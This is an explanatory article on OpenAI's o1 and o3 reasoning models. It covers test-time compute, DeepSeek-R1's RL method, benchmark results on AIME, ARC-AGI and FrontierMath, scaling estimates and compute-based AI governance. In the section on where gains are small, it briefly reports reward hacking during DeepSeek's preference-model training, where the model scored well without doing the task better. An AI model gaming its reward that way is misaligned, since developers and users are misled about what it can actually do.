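# OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models and the shift to test-time compute

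## What are o1 and o3, and how does thinking longer improve their answers?

o1 and o3 are large language models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that write out a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Like other language models they read and write text in tokens, units of about a short word or part of one. Most of their knowledge comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. What sets them apart is a large further stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The reasoning text is the model's chain of thought, and a language model that has learned through RL to use a long one is a reasoning model. Every token of reasoning takes computation to produce. The computation that goes into an answer, as opposed to training, is test-time compute,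 or inference compute.

OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, together with o1-mini, a smaller and faster model that was good at coding. The full o1 followed on December 5. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, with record scores on the ARC-AGI family of puzzle tests, but it never released the version behind those scores, now known as o3-preview. A different model came out as o3 on April 16, 2025, alongside the smaller o4-mini. Both could use tools in the middle of a chain of thought. Examples in their system card, the safety report OpenAI (2025) published with them, include searching the web, running Python code and cropping an image. According to *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025), RL taught the models both how and when to use tools.

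Researchers already knew that prompting a model to write intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting) raises its accuracy, and that taking the most common of many answers raises it further. Noam Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, cite the model Minerva, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this kind of voting. Even earlier, Go and poker programs had shown that searching through possible continuations before each move can greatly improve their play.

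### What the training teaches

OpenAI wrote in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1-preview, that o1 learns through reinforcement learning to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and try another approach when the current one is failing. Nobody programmed these habits. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, recalled in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, that the team had debated at length how to get a language model to backtrack, and that backtracking appeared when they let the model think for longer as a baseline. His colleague Hunter Lightman had doubted that a program that only predicts the next token would do this, until he read chains of thought in which the model stopped, marked a step as wrong and went back.

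OpenAI has published little more about the method, and has not said how large the models are, which problems it trained them on or how it scored their attempts. In the system card for the full o1, OpenAI (2024) describes the pretraining data only in general terms, as public text, licensed material from partners and datasets built in-house.

The best public account of such training is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Haowei Zhang and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor of OpenAI. It describes the full method. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A simple rule scored each attempt on whether its final answer was correct and whether its reasoning and answer were in the required places, but not on the content of the reasoning.

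The algorithm then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, with a right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step and how far it can move from a reference copy. Because the reward applies to the whole chain, habits that tend to appear in successful chains, such as redoing a doubtful calculation, become more common. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from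 that problem.

DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, up to thousands of tokens, without any instruction to do so, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. Some of the growth came from a change DeepSeek made at step 8,200, when it doubled the maximum length of an attempt and both length and accuracy jumped.

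R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore started R1's training with a few thousand readable example chains, added a reward for keeping to one language, fine-tuned the model further on ordinary text, and ran a second round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. These changes made R1 much better at following instructions but improved its mathematics only slightly, with a final AIME score of 79.8%.

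### Three ways to spend computation on one exam

Training determines how well a model uses its chain of thought, but whoever runs the model chooses how much computation to use on each problem. OpenAI's results for o1 on the same AIME exam show three ways to use that computation.

The simplest method is to let the model write one long chain and take its answer. o1's accuracy with one attempt per problem, called pass@1, was 74%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 12% according to the main text of the announcement and 9.3% according to its appendix. The second method is to run the model 64 times on each problem and take the most common answer, a measure called consensus@64. This raised o1's score to 83%. For the third, OpenAI generated 1,000 attempts per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, a separate component that rates solutions. This raised the score to 93%,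 or 13.9 problems out of 15, which would place a student among the top 500 in the United States.

Voting works when the right answer is the most frequent one. If a model finds the right answer in 40% of attempts and its errors vary widely, a vote over 64 attempts will almost always select it. If the model finds the right answer in 20% of attempts but makes the same error in 30%, more attempts make that error more likely to win. This is probably why voting levels off early. According to Brown, Minerva's gains ended before 100 samples. A scorer can select a right answer even when it is not the most frequent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that 1,000 attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is above 99.99%. The result then depends on whether the scorer can recognise it.

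OpenAI's entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, shows how much work it can take to pick out a good answer from many candidates. OpenAI trained o1 further on coding problems to make the system, called o1-ioi, and *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes its method. The contest splits each problem into subtasks. For each subtask, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs and 256 test inputs, ran the programs on those inputs, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It scored each group using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, then submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask.

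Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so OpenAI's selection method added 57 points. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and used no selection, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. The model had already generated good solutions that the contest's judge could identify, but OpenAI's elaborate filter mostly missed them.

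### Where the gains are small

The scores that OpenAI published with o1-preview vary a good deal by subject.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), pass@1 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, consensus@64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), pass@1 | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, consensus@64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |
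| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects), pass@1 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, o1 outscored experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited to answer the same questions, though OpenAI said this did not mean o1 was more capable overall than someone with a doctorate. Choosing o1's answer by a vote among multiple attempts raised its score by nine points on AIME but by less than one on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o had already scored 88% on MMLU, which left little room to improve, and o1 scored slightly lower on it than o1-preview.

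Exams with definite answers also overstate this kind of model's general ability. When OpenAI asked human raters to compare anonymous answers to open-ended prompts, the raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some language tasks.

According to Brown, thinking longer helps more when a solution is much easier to check than to find. A Sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check, so more time helps. More time doesn't help someone who simply doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. Easy checking also matters in training, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable signal of success. DeepSeek had no rule that could provide this signal for tasks such as writing, so it used a learned model of human preferences. It limited that part of the training to a few hundred steps because longer runs led to reward hacking, in which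 the model being trained found ways to score well without doing the task better.

The gains did carry over to some practical work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o1-preview scored about 8 points above GPT-4o, and o1 scored nearly 9 points above o1-preview.

### Does o3 search?

OpenAI did not explain how o3 worked when it announced the model, and outside researchers disagreed about it. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, offered what he called speculation in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). He suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought for each task, perhaps much as Go programs search through moves. Those programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations branch by branch and concentrates on the promising ones. In o3, a second model would identify the promising chains. Chollet based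 this theory on the number of tokens o3 used, which could reach tens of millions for a single puzzle, far more than one chain can hold.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler description, writing that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up the RL further, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI agreed in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) and offered an explanation for the token count. In the expensive setting, ARC Prize had tested o3-preview with 1,024 samples per task, using 5.7 billion tokens across 100 tasks. That is roughly 55,000 tokens per sample, a plausible length for one chain of thought. Many separate attempts, perhaps followed by a vote, would therefore account for the total without a tree search.

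The cheaper setting supports his view. It used 6 samples per task and 33.5 million tokens for the same 100 tasks, again about 55,000 tokens per sample. So the expensive run seems to have made about 170 times as many attempts of the same length. Independent sampling would produce this pattern, but it would be an odd coincidence if a search that builds on its earlier branches did too.

R1-Zero is a useful test of whether search is necessary. It reasoned without an evaluator or a search tree, yet scored 77.9% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, slightly more than o1. A vote among 16 attempts raised that to 86.7%. DeepSeek had also kept learned reward models out of R1-Zero's training, for fear of reward hacking. R1-Zero's success counts against another of Chollet's suppositions, that a system like o3 must depend on chains of thought that human experts have written and labelled. However,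 DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on a lot of mathematics and code, and on some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had seen plenty of worked reasoning before RL began. Its results also show only that a model can reach such scores without search, not what OpenAI did.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes o1, much as McAleese does, as a language model trained through RL to reason. It also reports a trial of an early o3 on the olympiad problems that o1-ioi had faced. This time, OpenAI didn't group the programs or use a scoring function. It drew 1,024 solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold threshold of about 360. What o3 did in its chains of thought partly explains the score. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second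 program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both on small inputs and compared the outputs. o3 had come to do this unprompted, whereas engineers had built a similar check around o1-ioi by hand.

OpenAI's learned scoring functions, which ranked o1's attempts on the AIME and at the olympiad, resemble Chollet's evaluator, but they were separate from the model and chose among finished attempts. The evidence therefore favours McAleese's account of the models, and the backtracking that looks like search is ordinary text within a single chain. However, OpenAI has never published how it reduced 1,024 answers to one in the ARC-AGI test, so a scorer may have contributed to that result.

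Reasoning models still seem to benefit when a separate procedure selects among their answers. OpenAI did not report what o3 would have scored with o1-ioi's full pipeline. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) later reported a gold-medal score on the 2025 olympiad using gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable reasoning model, with a pipeline much like o1-ioi's, which generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks the groups.

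### From separate models to a setting

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it said it was merging the reasoning of its o-series with the conversational abilities of its GPT series. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* took this to refer to GPT-5, which was then expected that summer. GPT-5 did reason, and more efficiently than o3. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5's performance on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond.

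By 2026 the amount of reasoning had become a setting on the main model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists "GPT-5.2 (high)" with a rating of 2590 on Codeforces problems, compared with 2266 for o4-mini at its high setting. Systems can also usefully work for longer. Brown estimates that o1 worked for seconds and o3 for minutes, while software that runs current models in repeated or parallel sessions keeps them working for days or weeks. OpenAI has since removed o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT and is retiring them from its service for developers.

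## What did o3's record scores show, and did the released model match them?

The scores that made o3 famous came from ARC-AGI, a test François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid in each of three pairs might contain several shapes, and the second might keep only the largest. The solver must produce the output for a fourth grid and get every square right.

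Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system handles new problems rather than how much it already knows. Each task has its own rule, so memorising answers to other tasks helps little. The puzzles avoid language and facts about the world, and assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. In Chollet's view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures learned from text and responds to a prompt by fetching the one that fits. That can work very well on an exam that resembles earlier ones, but it fails when no stored procedure fits. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later.

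The first reasoning models improved on this only modestly. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, reported that o1-preview scored 18% on a set of unpublished tasks, against 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without this kind of reasoning. o1-preview also took 70 hours on 400 public tasks that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes. ARC Prize concluded that o1 had moved from memorising answers to memorising ways of reasoning, and would still struggle with problems that needed a new one.

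Although ARC-AGI-1 resists memorisation, ARC Prize says that brute-force programs containing no AI can solve at least half of it by trying many possible rules. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 programs per task and checking them against the example pairs. GPT-4o's 5% score came from a plain prompt, so some of the gap between that score and o3's record may be due to the number of attempts.

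### The December 2024 test

ARC Prize tested o3-preview on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to a company's servers to test that company's model. OpenAI asked for two settings. o3-preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024.

The extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The larger run used about 170 times as much computation as the smaller, but the time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so many attempts must have run in parallel. The score rose by 11.8 points, which closed about half of the remaining gap to 100%.

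OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so any price for these runs is an estimate, and ARC Prize has revised its estimates twice. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1-pro, an expensive version of o1. On that basis it put the 6-sample run at $200 a task, which would make the 1,024-sample run about $34,000 a task. Since December 2025 it has assumed $80 per million tokens, the price of o3-pro, a similarly expensive version of the released o3:

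- 6 samples: 335,000 tokens per task × $80 per million = about $27
- 1,024 samples: 57 million tokens per task × $80 per million = $4,560

For all 100 tasks, the two runs cost $2,680 and $456,000. The larger run cost about $453,000 more and solved the equivalent of 12 more tasks, or roughly $38,000 per additional task. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a task.

### How much the record proved

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training set. This was allowed, since the set is meant for practice and the 100 test puzzles each have their own logic. But the puzzles share a format and many recurring ideas, so a high score is weaker evidence that a system can handle new problems if it has already practised on hundreds of similar ones. ARC Prize did not test a version of o3-preview without this training, so we can't tell from the December results how many points the training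 added.

Programs that used little computation had also come close to the record by then. ARC Prize runs a contest for such programs on the Kaggle platform, and a large ensemble of the entries, which combines their answers, could reach 81% on another private set of tasks. This shows that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 no longer required a general-purpose model, although the ensemble might not have beaten o3-preview's 75.7% on the same tasks. The contest entries could only solve these puzzles, while o3-preview was a language model that OpenAI had also tested on mathematics and programming.

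On the 400 public tasks, o3-preview scored 91.5% with 1,024 samples, and ARC Prize described the tasks it missed as straightforward for humans. If it had acquired a general ability to infer rules, one would expect it to fail mainly on puzzles that people find hard.

Knowing all this, Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but not artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought that no amount of extra computation would have taken GPT-4 to such scores, and that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before. He attributed the change to a new architecture. This fit his conjecture that o3 searches among chains of thought, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a language model with more reinforcement learning. He did not consider o3 AGI because it failed some easy tasks and early signs suggested that it might score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computation,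 while a smart person would score over 95% without training. He said AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

### The released model

When OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize tested it at three reasoning-effort settings. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March with puzzles that combine several interacting rules, it scored below 3% at both low and medium effort.

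At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right. Those 37 tasks were not a fair sample, so the 82% doesn't show that o3 nearly matched o3-preview. Answers to easy tasks came back sooner, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that models had also failed at lower settings. With about 30 correct answers, o3's score on all 100 tasks could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on how it did on the missing 63. The smaller o4-mini had a higher partial score, with 89% on the 29 tasks it returned. ARC Prize kept both results off its leaderboard.

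A complete test followed within two months. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, o3 at high effort scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly ahead of o4-mini, and 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2. According to the post, tests at high reasoning settings repeatedly timed out because ARC Prize's software waited for each complete answer in a single request.

| Model and setting | Reported | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
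|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 5% | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% | – |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | – |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | – |
| Released o3, low effort | April 2025 | 41% | 1.9% |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | 2.9% |
| Released o3, high effort | June 2025 | 60.8% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini, high effort | June 2025 | 58.7% | 6.1% |
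| o3-pro, high effort | June 2025 | 59.3% | 4.9% |

So the released o3 did not match the record. Its best result was 15 points below o3-preview's cheaper run and 27 below the expensive one. OpenAI told ARC Prize of several differences between the two models:

- o3-preview could handle only text, while the released o3 also accepts images.
- The released o3 does not offer the level of test-time compute that o3-preview had.
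- OpenAI did not train the released o3 directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize thinks it probably met some of the tasks anyway, since they are all over the internet.
- OpenAI fine-tuned the released o3 for chat and use in products.

Any of these could have lowered the score, and because they all changed at once, the results don't show which ones did. Compute is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI had told ARC Prize to set a number of samples for o3-preview as well as the reasoning effort. But the more expensive o3-pro did not recover the difference. It cost $4.16 a task on ARC-AGI-1, about eight times as much as o3, and scored slightly lower.

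Even without direct training on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the released o3 scored more than three times as high as o1-preview, and at high effort it cost only $0.50 a task. Such training may have added points to the December record, but it can't explain most of the rise since GPT-4o. The results on ARC-AGI-2 limit how much to read into that rise. Chollet had guessed that o3 would score "under 30%" on that test, and the released model scored far lower. It could infer one simple rule quite often, but it almost never managed several interacting rules.

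### A similar gap on FrontierMath

OpenAI also announced in December that o3 had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, where earlier models had solved about 2%. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check.

Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. OpenAI had said at the launch that its own 25% came from aggressive test-time compute settings, and the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested, as with ARC-AGI. Epoch AI also pointed out that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, and that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's case and 290 in its own. The 10% therefore doesn't prove that the 25% was false, but it was a much better guide to what a customer would get.

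FrontierMath raised a further problem that ARC-AGI did not, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Epoch AI said its contract had prevented it from speaking earlier, and admitted it should have pushed for more openness. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch AI was holding back a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

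No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath, and differences in compute and between the models could explain the whole gap. But OpenAI ran the December test itself, on problems it mostly owned, so outsiders had to take the 25% on trust. ARC Prize, by contrast, ran its own test on tasks it controlled and published the number of samples and tokens alongside the score.

Models have since scored far higher than either figure. FrontierMath now includes Tier 4, a set of research-level problems harder than the ones o3 faced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, and the benchmark list on Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* page gives a best score of 100%.

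### Current scores on ARC-AGI

As of late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a best score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, shared by several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the best score on ARC-AGI-2, at 95.8%. Seventeen months earlier, o3 had scored 6.5% on that benchmark.

Small systems have caught up too. In the Kaggle contest, where entrants must run their programs offline, the 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that entry relied heavily on synthetic data, so it had trained on artificial puzzles much as o3-preview had trained on the public ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

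ARC-AGI-3 instead puts the model into small game-like environments without instructions, where it has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI systems scored below 1% when Chollet (2026) introduced the test in March. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

That figure depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. In September, the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% also came with the Provider Adapter. Faisal reports that it scores 70.3% with the Standard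 harness, behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 81.2%.

The adapter supplies memory but no hints about the games, so the higher scores are real evidence of ability. They are harder to compare between companies, which is why ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. With the Standard harness, its total cost fell from about $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum effort, because a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves. In contrast, o3-preview's higher score had cost 170 times as much as its lower one.

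ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Ordinary people may not find such tasks easy. If they don't, a low AI score would not meet the criterion that Chollet set out in 2024.

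## How far does test-time compute scale, and what did it change in forecasts and governance?

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME exam. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against test-time compute. In both, the points lie close to a rising straight line.

The compute axes are logarithmic. On an ordinary axis each step to the right adds a fixed amount, but on a logarithmic axis it multiplies by a fixed factor, so the distance from 1 to 10 equals the distance from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart means

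score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute),

where *b* is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. If raising the score from 20% to 50% takes the price of an answer from $1 to $10, the next 30 points take it to $100.

### What the slopes imply

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100. If so, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% over a hundredfold increase in test-time compute, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase, and from about 33% to 66% over the same increase in RL compute, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

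Ord rounds the RL slope to half the test-time slope. The same gain then takes twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute, so the multiplier is squared. Tripling test-time compute gives about the same gain as using ten times as much RL compute, and a hundredfold increase in test-time compute gives the same gain as a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

The rounding matters somewhat, since with the unrounded slopes RL would need about 4,300 times the compute to go from 20% to 80%. A chart from o3's launch fits Ord's figure better. It shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three for o1 and one more for o3, an average of 15.5 points per tenfold increase.

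Such a poor rate of return was still a bargain at first, because RL was a tiny part of the training bill. Ord supposes, for illustration, that o1's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Setting pretraining at 1, the cost of each further tenfold increase in RL is:

| RL compute before | Total before | Total after | Total multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
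| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

While RL compute is still small relative to pretraining compute, a one-time 9% increase in training spending gives an improvement that would otherwise require three times as many tokens in every answer. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the same improvement requires a total training budget 5.5 times as large. xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI had already reached that point, though the video's chart had no numbers.

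Ord extrapolated further and estimated that a gain like the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times more RL compute. Each of those jumps took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies put the equivalent increase in test-time compute at roughly 1,000 times, and Ord squared that to get the figure for RL. He also believed that pretraining had stalled. He concluded that AI companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and could now mostly use it to make models think for longer.

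Two charts with unlabelled axes and one exam are limited evidence for this. Percentage scores also can't keep rising at a steady rate, because they can't pass 100%. Returns can fall a long way near the top. Between o3-preview's two ARC-AGI runs, the score rose only about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 30 on o1's AIME chart.

The two slopes are not independent either. The test-time chart shows a model that had already gone through RL, and without RL the model could not have made good use of such long chains. Ord accepts this, and thinks enabling longer chains may be RL's most important legacy for language models. But if RL makes long thinking useful, the RL slope understates RL's contribution.

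Ord also checked his rule by comparing o1 with o3, which had ten times the RL compute. o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. However, OpenAI may also have changed the pretrained model, the training problems and the algorithm, and any of these changes could have reduced token use.

### How much pretraining was the reasoning worth?

To express o1's improvement as an amount of pretraining, Epoch AI fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute. From this curve, it estimated that a conventional model would need about 9 times GPT-4o's estimated pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. The reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training cost.

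Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could roughly separate the gains from training from the gains from longer thinking. Its central estimate was again about tenfold, within a range from 1 to 100, with training and longer thinking contributing about equally. Ord attributes most of the improvement to longer thinking. The split depends on how long the model thinks, and Claude's extended thinking made its output 10 to 20 times longer, so neither split necessarily applies to other reasoning models or thinking lengths.

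Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain because it had few data points, could not rule out that test questions had leaked into training data, and had to guess which conventional model each reasoning model came from. Its comparison of many benchmarks is more reliable. About 10% of them showed essentially no gain from reasoning, including one that involves guessing where a photograph was taken.

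Epoch AI separately analyzed how long RL compute could keep growing. OpenAI had increased it tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released about four months apart. DeepSeek's R1, which scored about as well as o1, used roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of training compute) in its RL stage. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. If o1 used about as much RL compute as R1, the largest runs used about 170 times more, and tenfold growth every three to five months would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

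Epoch AI and Ord agreed that the early pace could not last. Epoch AI was more hopeful about what would follow, because better data and algorithms might explain much of the progress that others credited to compute.

### Reasoning models as teachers

Ord's pessimism depends on the assumption that test-time compute produces only an answer. In a much-discussed comment in early 2025, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that the main use of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor. Every problem that o1 solves can become a training example for o3. If o1 follows many dead ends before finding the answer, the developer can cut them out and train the next model on the cleaned-up reasoning. That model then reaches the answer directly and can use long reasoning for harder problems.

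Gwern compared search at answer time to a stimulant because it raises the score immediately but soon levels off, after which further gains require a better model. On this view, a company has good reason to keep its strongest model private and use the compute to train the next one. Outsiders would later see a cheaper model without ever learning what it came from.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices, then repeated the cycle. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that the final program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, against the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without search, the network still scored 3,055, about the level of a professional.

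Unlike Go, though, most tasks have no clear winner, and a developer who can't tell good reasoning from bad will train the next model on both. The more modest part of Gwern's claim has firm evidence. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning partly on output from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia trained a Llama-Nemotron model partly on output from R1. Both models scored well after an RL stage that used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. But in both cases one company's model learned from another's, which can help a company catch up faster without advancing the frontier.

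### How forecasts moved

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence barely changed after the o3 announcement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of "strong" AGI moved about one year earlier, to mid-2031, but it had drifted between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023. The date on the prediction market Manifold moved from 2030 to 2029, but it had also been fluctuating. Forecasters may already have expected an advance like this, since chain-of-thought prompting was not new.

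The evaluation organisation METR used a more concrete measure, a model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In April 2025 it estimated a time horizon of about 90 minutes for the released o3, which was above the earlier trend of horizons doubling about every seven months.

METR later revised the trend. For models from 2024 onwards, *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons double about every 3.5 months, which is tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of this growth did not come from ever longer and more expensive runs. Growth from that source would end when the runs became unaffordable. A simple check is whether the cost of a run doubles faster than the horizon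 does.

A comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute, which can happen only once. If progress then returned to its earlier rate, it would stay less than a year ahead of the old trend.

The company-level data fit only part of that account. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad capability index about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. This timing would fit a one-time speed-up at each company if Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI. But progress at both companies seems to have continued at the faster rate, whereas a one-time speed-up should have faded.

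Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, but cannot attribute it to test-time compute because heavier RL, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months. One of its four measures, built from the WeirdML programming test, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, and recent RL may not have prepared models for those conditions.

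### Governance by training compute

Governments have used training compute to pick out the few models that might be dangerous. The EU AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶, as does California's SB 53. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) argues that reasoning models threaten this approach. The argument depends on where companies use the extra inference compute.

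Suppose they use it in deployment, when customers ask questions. Ord's rule of thumb is

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × extra orders of test-time compute.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual test-time compute would then perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8 orders of magnitude). It would fall below all these thresholds while matching the performance of models well above them. Adding test-time compute to the threshold would not easily fix this, because regulators would then have to regulate how people use models as well as which models exist.

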